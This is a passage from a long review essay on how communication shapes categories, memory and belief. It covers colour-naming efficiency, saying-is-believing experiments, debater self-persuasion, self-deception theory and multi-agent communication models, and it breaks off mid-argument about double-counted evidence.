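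The argument supports the view that limited agents' goals affect how they see things, not only what they say. It doesn't show that communication has this effect, because the animal acts alone. But if a monkey's survival also depended on warning others, useful warnings would be part of the payoff, and the same reasoning would apply.

### From local success to efficient vocabularies

Nobody calculates *F* when choosing a colour word, so there must be some other way for languages to become efficient. Imel, Futrell and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based imitation dynamics can yield efficiently compressed population-level vocabularies*, simulated one possibility. Their senders see a number from 0 to 99, sometimes mistaking it for a nearby one, and send one of 100 words. Receivers guess the number. If the guess is off by *d*, both players earn

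$$e^{-\gamma d^2}$$

When γ is 0.001, a guess that is off by ten still earns 90% of the full payoff, but when γ is 10, a guess that is off by one earns almost nothing. Players then copy what others do, favouring choices with high payoffs, but they sometimes misperceive the situation in which the other player made the choice.

Imel and colleagues ran 800 simulations with different values of γ and different starting points. Almost all the resulting vocabularies came close to the information-bottleneck limit, and they were more efficient than shuffled versions of themselves. Stricter payoffs produced finer vocabularies, which also fell further short of the limit. No vocabulary reached 4 bits of accuracy, although about 4.6 bits were possible. They suggest that imprecise copying blurs the boundaries between words and so keeps complexity down.

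So a community can develop an efficient vocabulary even if its members only copy what works. But the researchers calculated accuracy for an ideal listener who draws the best possible conclusion from each word, and the simulated receivers may do worse. The players' eyesight also stays the same, so their words can't change what they see.

Neural networks have produced similar results. In Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, networks that played a colour game developed vocabularies about as efficient as human ones. This efficiency depended on the networks having to use discrete signals. In Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier's *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, networks that both communicated and learned from earlier networks developed efficient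 vocabularies that resembled human ones. Since efficient vocabularies can arise without human biology, it is harder to infer anything about human thought from the efficiency of human colour words.

### Categories with gaps

A popular alternative to efficiency is the idea that natural categories are *convex*, meaning that if two things belong to a category, so does everything between them. "Abnormal potassium" isn't convex, because normal levels lie between low and high ones. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that most simple words pick out convex regions, and suggested that convexity helps people communicate efficiently.

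Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) prove in *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems* that neither convexity nor efficiency guarantees the other. For example, someone might need to tell a friend whether to walk straight (forwards or backwards) or turn (left or right). Each word covers two opposite directions with a gap between them, so its category isn't convex, but this vocabulary can still be the most efficient one. Real languages also have words with such gaps. Northern Paiute, a Native American language, has terms that grandparents and grandchildren use for each other, although parents come between them on the family tree.

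In the other direction, any set of convex categories will be useless to people whose conversations all fall inside one of them. A single word for snow and ice might serve most communities well, but not one that has to discuss the difference every day. Languages in cold regions are in fact less likely to put snow and ice in the same category. (A vocabulary that conveys nothing also has zero complexity, as Imel and Zaslavsky acknowledge, so on the bottleneck measure it is efficient in a trivial sense.)

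They also generated 971,525 perfectly convex ways of dividing the colour chips and found that many were very inefficient. Real colour categories are mostly convex, but so are the versions shifted around the colour wheel. Only 13% of languages were more convex than all their shifted versions, while 93% were more efficient.

The common laboratory practice of treating a compact group of similar items as a good category is justified only if mistaking one item for a similar one does little harm and people need to mention every item about equally often. Silvey and colleagues designed their experiment to meet both conditions.

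### Categories that pairs invent

Silvey and colleagues tested whether people who have to communicate form better categories than people who only sort things. They made 25 angular shapes by blending four random ones, and arranged them in a five-by-five square so that neighbours looked alike, with no obvious boundaries. Participants labelled the shapes with nonsense words such as "zipi" and could use as many or as few words as they liked.

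Twenty students worked alone, with all the shapes in front of them, and gave similar shapes the same word. Another 22 played a game in pairs. One student saw which shape was the target and sent a word, and the partner tried to pick it out. The pair earned 15 points for the right shape and fewer the further the guess was from the target, down to 1. Then they saw the correct answer and swapped roles. Each pair played 100 turns, in four rounds of 25. One pair ran out of time, which left ten pairs.

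With unlimited memory, a pair would have used 25 words, one for each shape. With fewer words, they should have given each one an equal block of neighbouring shapes, so that a guess in the middle of the block was never far off. Silvey and colleagues measured how unequal the categories were by dividing the difference in size between the largest and smallest by the average size, so equal categories score zero. If someone divides the 25 shapes into five categories, and the largest has ten shapes and the smallest has two, the score is 8 divided by 5, or 1.6.

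| | Students sorting alone | Students communicating |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of categories | 6.0 | 9.95 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 1.37 | 3.98 |
| Average inequality in category size | 1.17 | 1.54 |

The communicating students made more distinctions, as one would expect, but used them less well. Some of their words covered shapes from separate parts of the square. In the last two rounds, partners' categories were no more alike than those of two people who had sorted alone with the same list of words. Still, the pairs did better than chance and improved from round to round.

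The pairs seem to have relied on a few memorable shapes. When asked afterwards to draw what they remembered, students could typically produce two to five shapes with their words and were vague about the rest. An early success with one of these shapes probably fixed a word's meaning, which the pair then stretched to cover whatever else they needed to name. Students who sorted alone produced more evenly sized categories, which in that respect suited the game better. Pairs might have done better if they had sorted the shapes by appearance first and then agreed on words.

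Silvey and colleagues point out that the comparison wasn't entirely fair. The solo task took 15 minutes and required no memory, while the game took an hour and required players to remember what each word meant. So the memory load could have produced the untidy categories even without a partner. The game may also have been too short. Each shape was the target only four times, whereas Weber and Camerer's pairs were still getting faster after many rounds with the same 16 photographs.

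The follow-up experiments in Silvey (2014), *The communicative emergence and cultural evolution of word meanings*, address some of these problems. In one, some of the people working alone categorized the shapes one at a time instead of all at once, which is closer to what the pairs had to do. Silvey also measured how often neighbouring shapes shared a category, after allowing for chance. Communicating pairs again made more distinctions than people working alone, but their categories were less compact and less alike.

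In the next experiment, each pair learned an existing set of categories before playing, then passed the categories they ended up with to a new pair. Over successive generations, the categories became more compact and partners agreed more. The number of categories fell but stayed higher than when people sorted alone. The muddled categories in the first experiment were therefore at least partly due to the codes being new, so one game between two strangers is a poor guide to how an established language affects its speakers.

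Group size also affects the categories people form. In *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola had groups of 2 to 50 people name unfamiliar items. Small groups formed different categories from one another, while large groups formed similar ones. In a large group, words that start out slightly more popular become far more likely to spread, so a chance event in one conversation has less effect.

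All these experiments measure the communicating players' categories by the words they sent each other. A player who used "zipi" for two unrelated shapes might have known that they looked nothing alike. The results therefore show that people's words can differ from what they see, which is compatible with their having private categories. They also show that putting those categories into words loses considerable information.

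### Learning without a listener

Learning may explain some of what looks like the influence of communication, since passing categories on made them tidier. In *Simplicity and informativeness in semantic category systems*, Carr, Smith and colleagues (2020) tested whether learners prefer simple categories or informative ones. They used 64 circles, in eight sizes, each containing a line at one of eight angles. The 224 learners were divided into 12 chains and had four labels to choose from. The first learner in each chain studied random labels for half the circles, then labelled all 64. Each later learner studied half of the previous learner's answers, then also labelled all 64. Participants earned money for learning the labels correctly and had nobody to communicate with.

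The researchers first simulated ideal learners with each preference. Learners who favour simplicity should lose categories over time and end up with stripes, such as "steep" and "shallow" regardless of size. Learners who strongly favour informative categories should keep all four labels and give each a quarter of the square, such as "small and steep".

To calculate how much this matters to a listener, suppose he hears a label and guesses the circle at the centre of that category. His loss is the squared distance between his guess and the correct circle on the eight-by-eight grid.

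| Categories | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| One category | 10.5 |
| Four random categories of equal size | about 10 |
| Three stripes, as equal as possible | 5.8 |
| Four equal stripes | 5.5 |
| Four quarters of the square | 2.5 |

In ten of the twelve chains, the human learners produced stripes, dividing the circles mainly by angle or by size. Eight of these chains ended with three categories, one with two and one with four. The other two chains ended with a single word for all the circles. Over the first ten generations the categories became simpler and easier to learn, but no more informative by Carr and colleagues' measure, which depends heavily on how many circles share a label.

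Three stripes are still much better for a listener than random categories, as the table shows. So researchers who see compact categories emerge could easily conclude that learners are trying to be informative, even though a preference for simplicity is enough to produce such categories. Carr and colleagues think this explains the result of an earlier experiment by Alexandra Carstensen and others, in which learning alone made categories more informative.

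More recent work by Imel and others suggests that individual learners do favour efficient categories in the information-bottleneck sense. This doesn't necessarily contradict Carr and colleagues, because that kind of efficiency depends on simplicity as well as accuracy. Even a one-word language lies on the theoretical limit of efficiency, with zero complexity and zero accuracy.

People keep more distinctions when they have a listener. In *Induction and interaction in the evolution of language and conceptual structure*, Carr (2019) compared chains of people who only learned a language with chains who also used it to communicate. Languages in the learning-only chains again ended up with few distinctions. Those used in live communication stayed expressive and developed structure within words, with parts of a word carrying parts of its meaning. Such languages are easier to learn and more useful.

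People who learn without a listener don't seem to preserve distinctions just because someone might one day need them. If memory works the same way for the doctor who can keep only four findings in mind, her categories will become simpler unless she expects to brief a colleague. But the learners' answers, like the colour-naming data, were only labels, and someone who called every circle by the same name could presumably still see that some were larger.

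### Sorting alone after learning labels

To find out whether words change private categories, researchers have to test people on a task that doesn't require words. In *Verbal labels promote representational alignment in the absence of communication*, Suffill and Lupyan asked three groups to sort unfamiliar shapes by how similar they looked. Two of the groups had already seen the shapes in a visual matching task, and one of those groups had seen each shape with one of two invented labels. Learning the labels made people sort the shapes more similarly, even though they never communicated with each other.

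This result is the most direct evidence here against separate vocabularies, because the participants were judging appearance and didn't have to name anything. Familiarity with the shapes can't explain it, since one group had the same visual practice without labels. But participants may have taken the labels as a hint about how the experimenters wanted them to sort, which would have changed their judgments without changing their perception.

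The labels also came from the experimenters, and everyone in the labelled group saw the same kind of two-way division. People who work out a code with a partner might be affected more, because they use the words to get something done, or less, because their code keeps changing. An experiment could test this by having people in pairs like Weber and Camerer's sort the photographs individually before and after the naming game. The code would have changed more than a manager's descriptions if, after twenty rounds of saying "coffee mugs", she began to group photographs by what was on the tables and paid less attention to the cupboards.

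## Experiments on what speaking does to the speaker's beliefs and memory

In the theorems about senders and receivers, sending a message does not change the sender's posterior, but real people's beliefs may change when they speak. Suppose a doctor plays down a fever because her colleague thinks the patient is fine, and later remembers the fever as milder than it was. Her choice of message has then changed her belief, even though she formed the belief first. Psychologists have tested for this effect since the 1950s by giving people a reason to slant what they say and then asking what they remember or believe.

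### Remembering the description instead of the person

In an influential 1978 experiment, Higgins and Rholes had participants read a short essay about a man whose behaviour could be interpreted favourably or unfavourably. Participants then wrote a description of him for someone who supposedly liked or disliked him, and were kinder when that person liked him. When they later tried to recall the essay itself, their memories were biased in the same direction, even if they were first asked two weeks later. Psychologists call this the "saying-is-believing" effect. It disappeared when people expected to write a description but never did, so knowing the other person's opinion wasn't enough to produce it.

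In *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005) investigated when the effect occurs. In their first experiment, an experimenter casually told each of 65 students in Cologne that someone called Armin liked, or didn't like, a person called Michael. The student read six ambiguous passages about Michael that could make him seem, for example, adventurous or reckless. The student then described Michael without naming him, supposedly so that Armin could pick him out from 30 other people. Ten minutes later, the experimenter said that Armin had succeeded or failed, and asked the student to write out the original passages as exactly as possible.

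Their second experiment, with 66 students, left out the feedback and varied who Armin was. He was either a fellow university student or a trainee hairdresser, and the students felt less similar to trainee hairdressers. In both experiments, two coders who didn't know which group a student was in scored the descriptions and the memories from −5 (extremely negative) to 5 (extremely positive). The table shows the difference in scores between students who thought Armin liked Michael and those who thought he didn't.

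| What the student heard about Armin | Gap in descriptions | Gap in memories |
|---|---|---|
| He identified Michael | 1.86 | 1.47 |
| He failed to identify Michael | 1.86 | 0.16 |
| He is a fellow student | 3.21 | 1.73 |
| He is a trainee hairdresser | 2.24 | 0.46 |

The first two rows share one figure for descriptions because the students wrote them before hearing whether Armin had succeeded. The two large gaps in memory are about 1.2 standard deviations, which is a big effect in psychology. The two small gaps could easily be due to chance.

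The students in the second row had slanted their descriptions before hearing that Armin had failed, yet their memories were nearly neutral. So slanting a description doesn't by itself overwrite the memory of the original passage. The other students probably retained much the same information as these students but didn't use it.

Researchers first explained saying-is-believing by how people store and rehearse information. Higgins later proposed that it depends on *shared reality* (recounted in Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff, 2021). According to Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine (2009), a shared reality requires that people feel they have the same inner view of something, have the right sort of motive for sharing it, and experience a successful connection. A student comes to treat their description of Michael as a reliable account of him when they give it to a trusted peer, but not when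 they are only being polite to a stranger.

In the second experiment, students who trusted Armin's judgment of people more also had more slanted memories. But the test of whether trust explained why students' memories differed between the two versions of Armin was just short of statistical significance. The students also slanted their descriptions somewhat less for the hairdresser, which may account for a little of the difference in memory. With only about 16 students in each condition, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, though a third experiment replicated the main findings.

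Later work supports the general pattern. Yin and Liu (2025), in *The Influence of Communication Modality on the "Saying-Is-Believing" Effect*, found the effect in China. People slanted their descriptions and memories more online than offline when the listener had a negative attitude, and less when the attitude was positive. Pinelli (2022), working with Davachi and Higgins, gave speakers two listeners with opposite attitudes. The speakers' memories shifted only towards the listener with whom they had created a shared reality. According to Wagner and Echterhoff, in *Mechanisms of biased memory in the context of shared reality creation*, slanting a message for some other reason, such as money, does not affect memory.

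The listener's later behaviour matters too. In *Adjusting shared reality*, Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins examined whether speakers' memories change when their connection with a listener changes after the message. When the listener belonged to another group, the effect on memory was absent if speakers learned only from the experimenter that he had understood them.

This counts against the simple view that forming beliefs and choosing what to say are separate stages, and also against the claim that speaking always changes belief. A doctor who softens her account of a fever for a colleague she respects may later remember the fever as milder than it was. Her memory probably won't change if she softens the account to avoid an argument with someone whose judgment she doubts.

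### Filling the gaps

An accurate reasoner would also give some weight to a trusted listener's opinion. Armin has met Michael, so his opinion is evidence about what Michael is like, but it is much weaker evidence about what was in the six passages the students had to recall. And if the students had only been drawing a sensible conclusion from Armin's opinion, it should have affected their recall even if they hadn't written a description first.

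Writing could affect the writer's beliefs because people lose track of where those beliefs came from. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient has an infection, and then a colleague who is right 80% of the time says the patient has one. She should raise her estimate to 80%. Out of respect for him, she writes a note that leans towards infection. A week later she remembers the note but not why she leaned that way, and treats it as a separate observation that is also right 80% of the time. Her estimate rises to 94% because she has counted her colleague's opinion twice.

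Any agent that stores conclusions without their sources can make this mistake, including a computer program. The doctor could prevent it by adding just one bit to the note, marking it as "written to suit him", and remembering to check that bit.

Fayyaz, Altamimi and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling the Effect of Audience Tuning on Generative Episodic Memory*, built a computer model of human memory in which the bias comes from filling gaps. Instead of essays about Michael, they used handwritten digits that were hard to classify, such as an image that a program might give a 50% chance of being a 3 and a 40% chance of being an 8. They treated the more likely reading of each digit as one attitude and the less likely one as the other.

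1. It converts the image into a grid of codes, each standing for a small visual pattern.
2. It keeps a random part of the grid and discards the rest, to represent limited memory.
3. To remember the image, it predicts the missing codes from the ones it kept, with a nudge towards the listener's reading.
4. It converts the completed grid back into an image, which the researchers can classify again.

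The remembered images shifted towards the listener's reading, much as people's memories do. When the researchers removed the nudge, ambiguous images stayed close to neutral on average. So in this model, limited storage creates gaps in memory but doesn't determine the direction of the shift.

For example, a doctor has ten findings, five that suggest an infection and five that don't. She remembers three of each kind and has to guess the other four. If she guesses evenly, she ends up with five and five again, though she may be wrong about individual findings. If all four guesses match her colleague's opinion, she ends up with seven findings that support it and three that don't. If she remembered nine findings, the same habit could shift the count by at most one.

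Fayyaz and colleagues built the bias into their model, so the model shows that biased guessing is enough to produce the effect, not that people's brains work this way. The model still helps to separate two limits. Every agent with too little storage has to guess at what it has lost, but it could do so without biasing the guess in a listener's favour.

### Debaters who convince themselves

*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) tested whether people who have an outside reason to slant their words also slant their beliefs. It studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, covering 19 motions. A random draw decides which side debaters argue, so they know that their assignment isn't evidence for that side. If people slant only their words, the debaters' beliefs should not shift toward the side they were assigned.

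The debaters learned the motion and their side, then had 15 minutes to prepare without research. Just before the debate began, they answered three kinds of question. First, they estimated the probability of a factual claim that would help one side if true. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, for example, the claim was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. Second, they estimated how likely the side proposing the motion was to win most of the debates in other rooms, so their answers did not reflect confidence in their own speaking. Third, they divided money between two charities, one of which was relevant to the motion.

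For the first two kinds of question, debaters could win a prize with probability 1 minus the Brier penalty, so honest answers gave them the best chance of winning. The two sides' answers still diverged. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the answers of debaters who proposed the motion and those who opposed it.

| | Before they knew their side | After preparing | After the debate |
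|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of facts that favour the motion | about 0 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Probability that the proposing side wins elsewhere | not asked | 5.9 | 7.9 |

Each difference after preparation was about a quarter of a standard deviation. The charity question showed no clear difference before the debate and a small one afterwards. At the two tournaments held online, Schwardmann and colleagues asked the factual questions again on the second day. The gap was still 80% as large as it had been just after the debates, although the debaters had argued about at least one unrelated subject in between.

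At the online tournaments, neither gap changed reliably over the hour, even though the debaters had listened to the other side. On average, they could name 2.8 opposing arguments before the debate and 3.5 after it. The debates did reduce differences that came from the debaters' own politics, perhaps because many had to argue against their own views.

These effects are real but modest. Schwardmann and colleagues put the average effect at 0.87 standard deviations in earlier laboratory studies and 0.18 across their own three measures. They suspect the laboratory figure is higher because researchers chose especially divisive topics and because studies with small effects often go unpublished. If both sides of an argument move equally far from the truth, the doctor who puts the probability of infection at 69% might move to about 73% after arguing that there is an infection. She would still be right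 not to give the risky antibiotic, which is worth giving only above 75%. But for one motion, about hiring private military companies to fight terrorists, the effect on factual beliefs was more than three times the average. A shift that large would take her to about 80%, and she would give the drug.

Debaters come to believe their own case even when nobody expects them to, and part of the reason seems to be that they look for arguments mainly on one side. After 15 minutes, they had come up with almost one more argument for their own position than for the other. There is nothing wrong with preparing this way, and any agent with limited time would do it. The mistake comes later, when they judge which side is stronger by the arguments they found. Someone who spends twice as long looking for arguments on her own side, and finds four there and two on the other, has no reason to think her side is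 stronger, but she can see that only if she remembers how she searched.

Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that the one-sided supply of arguments accounts for 44% of the shift in confidence but only 14% of the shift in factual beliefs.

Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, directly studied how people search for evidence. They gave people a persuasive task and measured both how one-sidedly they handled information and how persuasive they were. People who stood to gain from persuading others gathered evidence selectively. In the experiments about Michael, every student read the same six passages and had nothing to search for. This may be why trust in the listener mattered so much in those experiments, while debaters can change their own minds without trusting anyone.

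The size of a reward may also matter. In a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, people did a boring task and were then paid to tell someone else that it was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, those paid $1 later rated the task 1.8 points higher than a comparison group did, while those paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. The usual explanation is that $20 was reason enough to lie, whereas people who got $1 had to find some other reason for what they had said. This fits Wagner and Echterhoff's observation that slanting a description for money doesn't affect the speaker's memory.

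### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

Self-persuasion may be useful rather than a mistake. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argue that people evolved to deceive themselves because it makes them better at deceiving others. Someone who believes her own story doesn't show the signs that give away a conscious liar, which solves the problem of Wei Dai's leaky agent by making the leak harmless. She also avoids the mental effort of lying, and people may punish her less if they find out. Even when she isn't telling a particular lie, an inflated view of herself lets her show more confidence than is justified.

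The claim about effort bears on limited memory. Suppose a liar has prepared answers to eight yes-or-no questions, and there is no pattern to which answers are false. She needs eight bits to store the truth and eight more to store her story. If she believes the story, she needs only the eight bits that store it. But most lies aren't like this. If only one of her eight answers is false, she can store the truth and the number of the question she lies about, which takes eight bits plus three. If she lies about everything, she can store the truth and reverse each answer. An honest speaker needs only eight bits and still remembers the truth.

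So any bounded agent can make the saving, but it is large only for an agent that tells many irregular lies. Nervousness is more of a problem for humans, since a computer program can send a false message without showing any signs of it. Someone who could inspect the program's memory might still find the truth there.

Two experiments with 688 participants, reported in Schwardmann and van der Weele's *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), offer some support for the theory. People took an intelligence test and then bet on how well they had done, which gave them a reason to report their real beliefs. Those who already knew they could later earn money by persuading others that they had done well rated their chance of a good result about 6 percentage points higher than the others did, an effect of 0.31 standard deviations. The researchers also manipulated people's confidence. Their summary, *Persuasion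 and self-persuasion* (2020), reports that greater confidence made people more persuasive, both in what they said and in how they came across.

If people deceive themselves to hide visible signs of lying, they should do so less when they write. In a similar experiment by Solda and colleagues, people persuaded others in writing, and the effect on confidence was 0.11 standard deviations, about a third as large as in the spoken experiment. This fits the theory, but the written study used online workers and the spoken one used laboratory subjects, so the comparison isn't a proper test.

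The evidence from debates is weaker. Judges gave slightly higher scores to debaters whose factual beliefs before the tournament happened to suit the side they later drew, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

Philosophers have a more basic objection. On the traditional model described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception*, people deceive themselves as they would deceive someone else, by causing a belief they know is false. A self-deceiver would therefore have to believe both the truth and the falsehood at once. Von Hippel and Trivers reply that the mind is divided, so different mental processes can hold different information. This makes self-deception possible but undermines the claim that it saves effort. If an unconscious process still holds the truth, the person is storing both versions, so she might save attention while talking but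 not memory.

The psychologist Hugo Mercier doubts both the theory and the term, saying in Scientific American's *Living a Lie* that overconfidence may backfire in the long run and that no part of a person deliberately fools another. Mercier and Dan Sperber have argued that human reasoning developed to produce arguments, and that people persuade themselves as a by-product of searching for arguments on one side. Schwardmann and colleagues accept that their experiment can't distinguish this from the strategic theory, because either would lead debaters to believe what they argue.

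If self-deception helps people persuade others, a speaker who kept her beliefs accurate would lose some influence. But if self-deception is only a by-product of a one-sided search, she could correct for the search without losing influence.

### Forgetting what nobody mentioned

An honest conversation can also change memory through what it leaves out. Remembering one thing can make related things harder to recall later, which psychologists call *retrieval-induced forgetting*. Cuc, Koppel and Hirst reported in 2007 that when speakers retold some of the facts they knew, both they and their listeners became more likely to forget related facts that nobody had mentioned.

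In a handover, a doctor might tell her colleague about a patient's fever, blood pressure and test result, but leave out a mild rash. Everything she says is true, but both of them may then be less likely to recall the rash than if they had never talked about the patient, even if her colleague saw it himself that morning. If the rash turns out to matter, they may both have forgotten it, and then neither can remind the other.

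A computer with limited storage can also lose unmentioned facts, since many programs keep what they have used recently and delete the rest. But such a program would delete an unmentioned fact about this patient no sooner than an equally old fact about a different patient. In retrieval-induced forgetting, people forget related facts most, apparently because those facts compete with the ones they are trying to recall. The effect therefore looks like a peculiarity of human memory rather than a general result of limited storage, which requires only that something be deleted when storage is full.

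This kind of forgetting may be useful to a group even when it harms its members. *Creating shared memories in conversation* treats it, along with saying-is-believing, as one way a community comes to remember the same things. People who have talked to each other tend to remember and forget the same facts. In 2016, Coman and colleagues studied this in networks of people who talked in turn, and found that how much the group's memories converged depended on who talked to whom.

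People coordinate more easily when their memories converge, as with the two doctors who both relied on the temperature chart, but they get worse at pooling evidence as a group. If each of two doctors independently has a 70% chance of remembering the rash, there is a 91% chance that at least one of them will. If they remember and forget exactly the same things, the chance is 70%.

### What protects a speaker's beliefs

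Paying people to be accurate hasn't clearly helped, and it can't do much for people who don't realize that their beliefs have moved. At the two online tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues offered a prize of 5 euros on some questions and 50 on others. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 points to 5.0, but that drop could be due to chance. Debaters did slightly worse on these questions than the tournament's judges, who had no side to argue, a difference that Schwardmann and colleagues valued at about 2 euros when the prize was 50.

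Knowing that preparing a case changes what debaters believe isn't a reliable defence either. The judges, most of them experienced debaters, predicted a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs at the online tournaments, where the real gap was 7.8. So people in this community knew about the effect, and it still occurred. Debaters with more years of experience had a smaller gap in factual beliefs, about 4 points compared with 10 for the others, but they were just as biased about which side would win in other rooms.

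When people have an obvious reason for slanting a description, they may find it easier to correct their judgments, but not their memories. Echterhoff and colleagues describe a study in which Alexander Todorov explicitly told some participants to describe a person in a way that suited the listener. These participants' opinions of the person were not biased, but their memories of what they had read still were. A doctor in that position might judge a patient fairly today but misjudge them next week, with only the memory to rely on.

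The order in which people see the evidence and learn their incentives seems to matter more. In a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues, pairs of people negotiated opposite sides of a fictitious court case. Some learned their side before reading the evidence and others afterwards. Those who read the evidence first disagreed less about what a judge would award and what would be fair, by about one standard deviation on each question. A 2019 replication found smaller effects of 0.39 and 0.65, though these were still larger than the effects in the debates. In a study of financial advice by Uri Gneezy and colleagues, advisers' beliefs about a product similarly depended on whether they reviewed it before or after learning that they would earn a commission on it.

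These results are the best support in this literature for separating forming beliefs from choosing what to communicate. People who formed a view of the evidence before they had a side to argue were less biased afterwards, so their first belief survived at least in part. The students in Echterhoff and colleagues' experiments could not form a view first, because they heard what Armin thought of Michael before they read about Michael themselves. *How interpersonal communication affects communicators' memory*, a plan from the German research group FOR 2812, predicts that speakers who are confident in their initial judgment will be less prone to saying-is-believing.

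A written record should also help. The students had to reconstruct the passages from memory, and a student who could have reread them would have had no gaps to fill. A record would help the debaters less, because their problem was partly that they had collected one-sided material. They would need to record how they had searched as well as what they had found.

A doctor with little memory and no complete notes can follow this advice and still prepare for the handover if she asks early what her colleague has to decide, but not what he believes. If she waits until the end of her shift to think about him, she may already have forgotten the penicillin allergy. Once she knows he will be choosing an antibiotic, she has a reason to remember it. Learning that he thinks the patient is fine wouldn't help her choose which findings to keep, so she can leave that until she has made her own diagnosis.

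## Simulations and experiments with artificial agents

Researchers can set an artificial agent's memory to an exact size, which they can't do with a human volunteer. They can also penalize the agent for each message and compare what it has stored with what it sends.

### Reminding a forgetful partner

People often tell each other things they both already know. In *The Role of Cognitive Modeling in Achieving Communicative Intentions*, Walker and Rambow quote an example from a real discussion about Indian restaurants, in which everyone knew that Ramesh was Indian but someone still said, "Listen to Ramesh. He's Indian." In 1994, Walker and Rambow used Design-World, a simulation Walker had developed, to find out when such reminders are worth the effort.

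In Design-World, two agents furnish a two-room house together. Each agent has 12 pieces of furniture worth 10 to 56 points, and both know every value from the start. They take turns proposing a piece, and the partner accepts unless it can recall a better option.

An agent's memory is a grid of 4,096 locations (16 × 16 × 16). A pointer moves through the grid in random steps, and the agent stores each new fact at the pointer's current location. To recall a fact, the agent searches outwards from the pointer, up to a set distance. With a limit of 1, it can reach only seven locations and so remembers only the last few things it learned, while a limit of 16 lets it reach everything it knows. Recent and often-repeated facts are easiest to find, as they are in human memory.

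In Walker and Rambow's simulations, some agents only make a proposal, such as putting the green rug in the study, while others first remind their partner that the rug is worth 56 points. They ran 100 dialogues at each setting and scored each dialogue by the value of the furniture in the finished house, minus penalties for messages, inferences and memory searches.

| Price of a message | Price of searching one memory location | Effect of reminders |
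|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Harmful at search distances of 3 to 5 |
| 1 | 0.01 | Helpful at distances of 3 and above |
| 10 | 0 | Harmful at distances of 1 to 5 |

When searching takes no effort, a reminder saves none and can make other facts inaccessible, so an agent with a small memory may overlook a better piece. A reminder can save more effort than it requires when searching does take effort. In the second row, one message takes as much effort as searching 100 locations.

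So a doctor may have good reason to mention a penicillin allergy that her colleague read about that morning, depending on whether he would have to search his memory for it and what else he would lose track of while listening. To decide, she needs some idea of what he can easily recall, as well as what he knows. But this affects only what she says. The agents in Design-World knew all the values before they began talking, so the simulation doesn't test whether planning a message should change how an agent forms its beliefs.

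### One belief before a message and another after it

More often, team members have to learn about the world as they go, and each sees a different part of it. Pynadath and Tambe (2002) model this in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* by giving each agent two beliefs at every step.

1. The agent makes an observation and updates its belief.
2. It uses this belief to choose a message.
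3. It receives its teammates' messages and updates its belief again.
4. It uses the second belief to choose an action.

In symbols, if *ω* is the observation and *m* stands for all the messages sent at that step, the two beliefs at time *t* are

$$b^{t}_{\text{before}} = f\big(b^{t-1}_{\text{after}},\, \omega^{t}\big), \qquad b^{t}_{\text{after}} = g\big(b^{t}_{\text{before}},\, m^{t}\big)$$

The model therefore has separate stages built in, but they are harmless because Pynadath and Tambe assume perfect recall. A "belief" in their analysis is a complete list of everything the agent has observed and heard, so an agent loses no information by forming one. Bob, who threw away the comparison of two coin flips because it didn't change his estimate, would still have it on his list.

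If agents have perfect recall and there is no penalty for sending messages, no policy beats telling teammates every observation. The proof resembles the argument for Good's theorem. An agent that hears everything can work out what it would have heard under any other policy, and then act as it would have acted under that policy. Planning for a team is also easier without a penalty, about as hard as planning for a single agent. With a penalty, finding the best plan is NEXP-complete, which means that the time it takes can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

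If messages are a burden to send, an agent has to decide which ones are worth sending. Tambe's earlier program STEAM reported that the team had reached its goal if the probability of confusion times the harm it would do exceeded the burden of sending the message. Suppose a doctor learns that an infection has cleared, and there is a 30% chance that her colleague won't notice and will go on treating it, which would do 5 units of harm. The expected harm is 1.5 units, so telling him is worthwhile if the burden of doing so is smaller than that.

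Pynadath and Tambe derived a more exact rule for the same decision, and found that STEAM sends too many messages in a wide range of situations. But their rule adds up the consequences of every possible sequence of events. With ten states, ten sets of observations and ten steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences, so an agent with limited computing power might do better to send a few unnecessary messages.

In a later approach by Asmar and Kochenderfer, agents communicate less, sending only the joint action they suggest. Their teammates then rule out any beliefs that wouldn't have led to that suggestion. The team performed almost as well as one with central control. But this can't work in every game. In the sum game that Bedaywi and colleagues describe, Alice suggests 00 whatever number she holds, so her suggestion doesn't rule out any beliefs.

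### Counting the same evidence twice

Sending probabilities may be a good compromise between sending every observation and sending only a suggested action. *Belief sharing* (Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated agents that search a network of locations for an object. An agent's sensor detects the object 80% of the time when it is there and gives a false alarm 20% of the time when it isn't. The agents tell each other how likely they think the object is to be at each location, and treat what they hear as a new observation.

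In one simulation, two agents started with the same weak belief that the object was at one of two locations. The researchers restricted the agents' movements so they couldn't gather more evidence. The agents still became more confident as they exchanged beliefs, which Çatal and colleagues call an echo chamber.

The cause is easiest to see with logarithms, because combining independent evidence then becomes addition. Let *π* be the log odds that both agents start with, and let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the evidence each has gathered. Each agent's own belief is *π* plus its evidence. If the first agent adds the second agent's belief to its own, it gets

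$$(\pi + e_1) + (\pi + e_2) = 2\pi + e_1 + e_2$$

The correct total is *π* + *e*₁ + *e*₂, so the agent has counted the starting belief twice. The error grows with every exchange. If two agents both think there is a 60% chance (odds of 1.5 to 1) that the object is at a certain location, and neither sees anything new, every exchange still squares the odds.

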